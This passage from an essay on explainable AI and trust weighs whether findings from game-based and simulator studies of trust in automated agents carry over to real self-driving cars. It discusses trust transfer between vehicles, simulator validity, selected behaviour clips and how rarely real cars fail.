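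Hunter and colleagues tested whether trust carries over from one vehicle to another. Their 48 participants rode in a simulated automated car and on a small automated vehicle for pavements, one in the morning and the other in the afternoon. They wore virtual-reality headsets and sat on a moving platform. Trust in the first vehicle grew about equally whether it was the car or the pavement vehicle, and the type of vehicle had no significant effect on any of five aspects of trust. But each comparison was between two groups of 12, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

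The evidence that trust carried over is weaker still. Hunter and colleagues compared six people who had already ridden in the car with 12 who had not, separately for cautious and aggressive driving. They compared five aspects of trust at four points in time for each driving style, which makes 40 tests. About two of these should reach significance by chance, and two did, both concerning trust in the developers' intentions.

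The interviews are more informative. Of the 24 people who rode in the car first, 13 said that their trust had carried over to the pavement vehicle and four said it had not. Several assumed that both vehicles had the same developers or software. Transferring trust on that basis is sensible if the vehicles share a controller, but not if they share only a brand. A driver who trusts Tesla's driver assistance, for example, might trust its robotaxis just because of the name.

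Research findings about trust could carry over from games to driving even if trust itself does not. For example, an explanation could affect trust in the same way in both settings without anyone trusting a car because a Pac-Man agent played well.

### How much can a simulator show?

A simulator has *absolute validity* if it gives the same values as driving on the road, such as the same number of takeovers per hour. It has *relative validity* if it only gets the differences right, such as whether drivers take over more with one display than with another. Relative validity is enough for designers choosing between displays, but a regulator who must know how many failures drivers will miss needs absolute validity.

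Absolute validity is doubtful in studies of trust. Ebinger and colleagues had to threaten to withhold part of participants' fee because a simulated crash can't hurt anyone. Hunter and colleagues told participants that the vehicle was 100% reliable. Participants could signal that they wanted to take over, but the vehicle didn't respond. Some found the pavement vehicle too bumpy, which may have affected their ratings even though the simulator caused the bumps. Simulator sessions are also too short to show how drivers' attention changes over weeks.

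Simulators, however, can let researchers compare people's trust with a known level of performance, as games do. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* set the car's performance at 95%, 80% or 70%. But even the 95% car fails far more often than one that people could use on the road. Drivers who adjust well to the difference between 95% and 80% may not notice the difference between one failure in 10,000 miles and one in 1,000.

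### What is likely to carry over

The best reason to use games is that researchers can show people an untested explanation of a real learned controller without endangering anyone. They can also replay any moment and measure how often the controller fails. Researchers can't use scripted cars to study how people respond to a learned controller's own weaknesses, and cars on the road fail too rarely for this kind of study.

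Negative results from games may be more useful to car designers than positive ones. If a display doesn't help people judge an agent when they have unlimited time and nothing else to do, it is unlikely to help a driver who has two seconds to decide. But this reasoning fails if the participants didn't try or the game confused them. Huber and colleagues' counterfactual pictures, for example, didn't help people choose between Pac-Man agents but might still help drivers choose between cars.

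The finding that satisfaction and confidence are poor guides to understanding probably carries over to driving. It appeared in Frogger, in the gridworld and in simulated highway driving, and there is little reason to think that people judge their own understanding better when the subject is a car. So far, though, the driving evidence, like the game evidence, comes from people looking at a screen.

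Clips of selected behaviour could also help someone choosing a car or deciding whether to accept an update, since they can be watched without driving. Menkes and colleagues' highway study supports this, although its car had an unusually simple flaw. Finding the right clips would be harder for a car that rarely fails. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm chose its clips from 50 games of Pac-Man. If a car fails once in 10,000 miles, 50 drives of 30 miles have only about a 14% chance of including a failure. Designers would have to search through far more driving or create difficult situations in a simulator.

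Figures from games and other simple tasks are much less likely to hold for driving. Guo and Yang's participants saw drones give wrong alerts 10% to 30% of the time, so the weights they gave to failures may not apply to a driver who sees her first failure after a year. The Amidar results don't show how brittle a car would be, but they are a good reason to test how cars cope with small changes.

Games are least informative about how well people pay attention over long periods when nothing goes wrong. Researchers could ask people to supervise an agent for an hour a day over several months and have it fail only once or twice. But this study would no longer be quick or cheap, and participants would still have much less reason to pay attention than a driver has.
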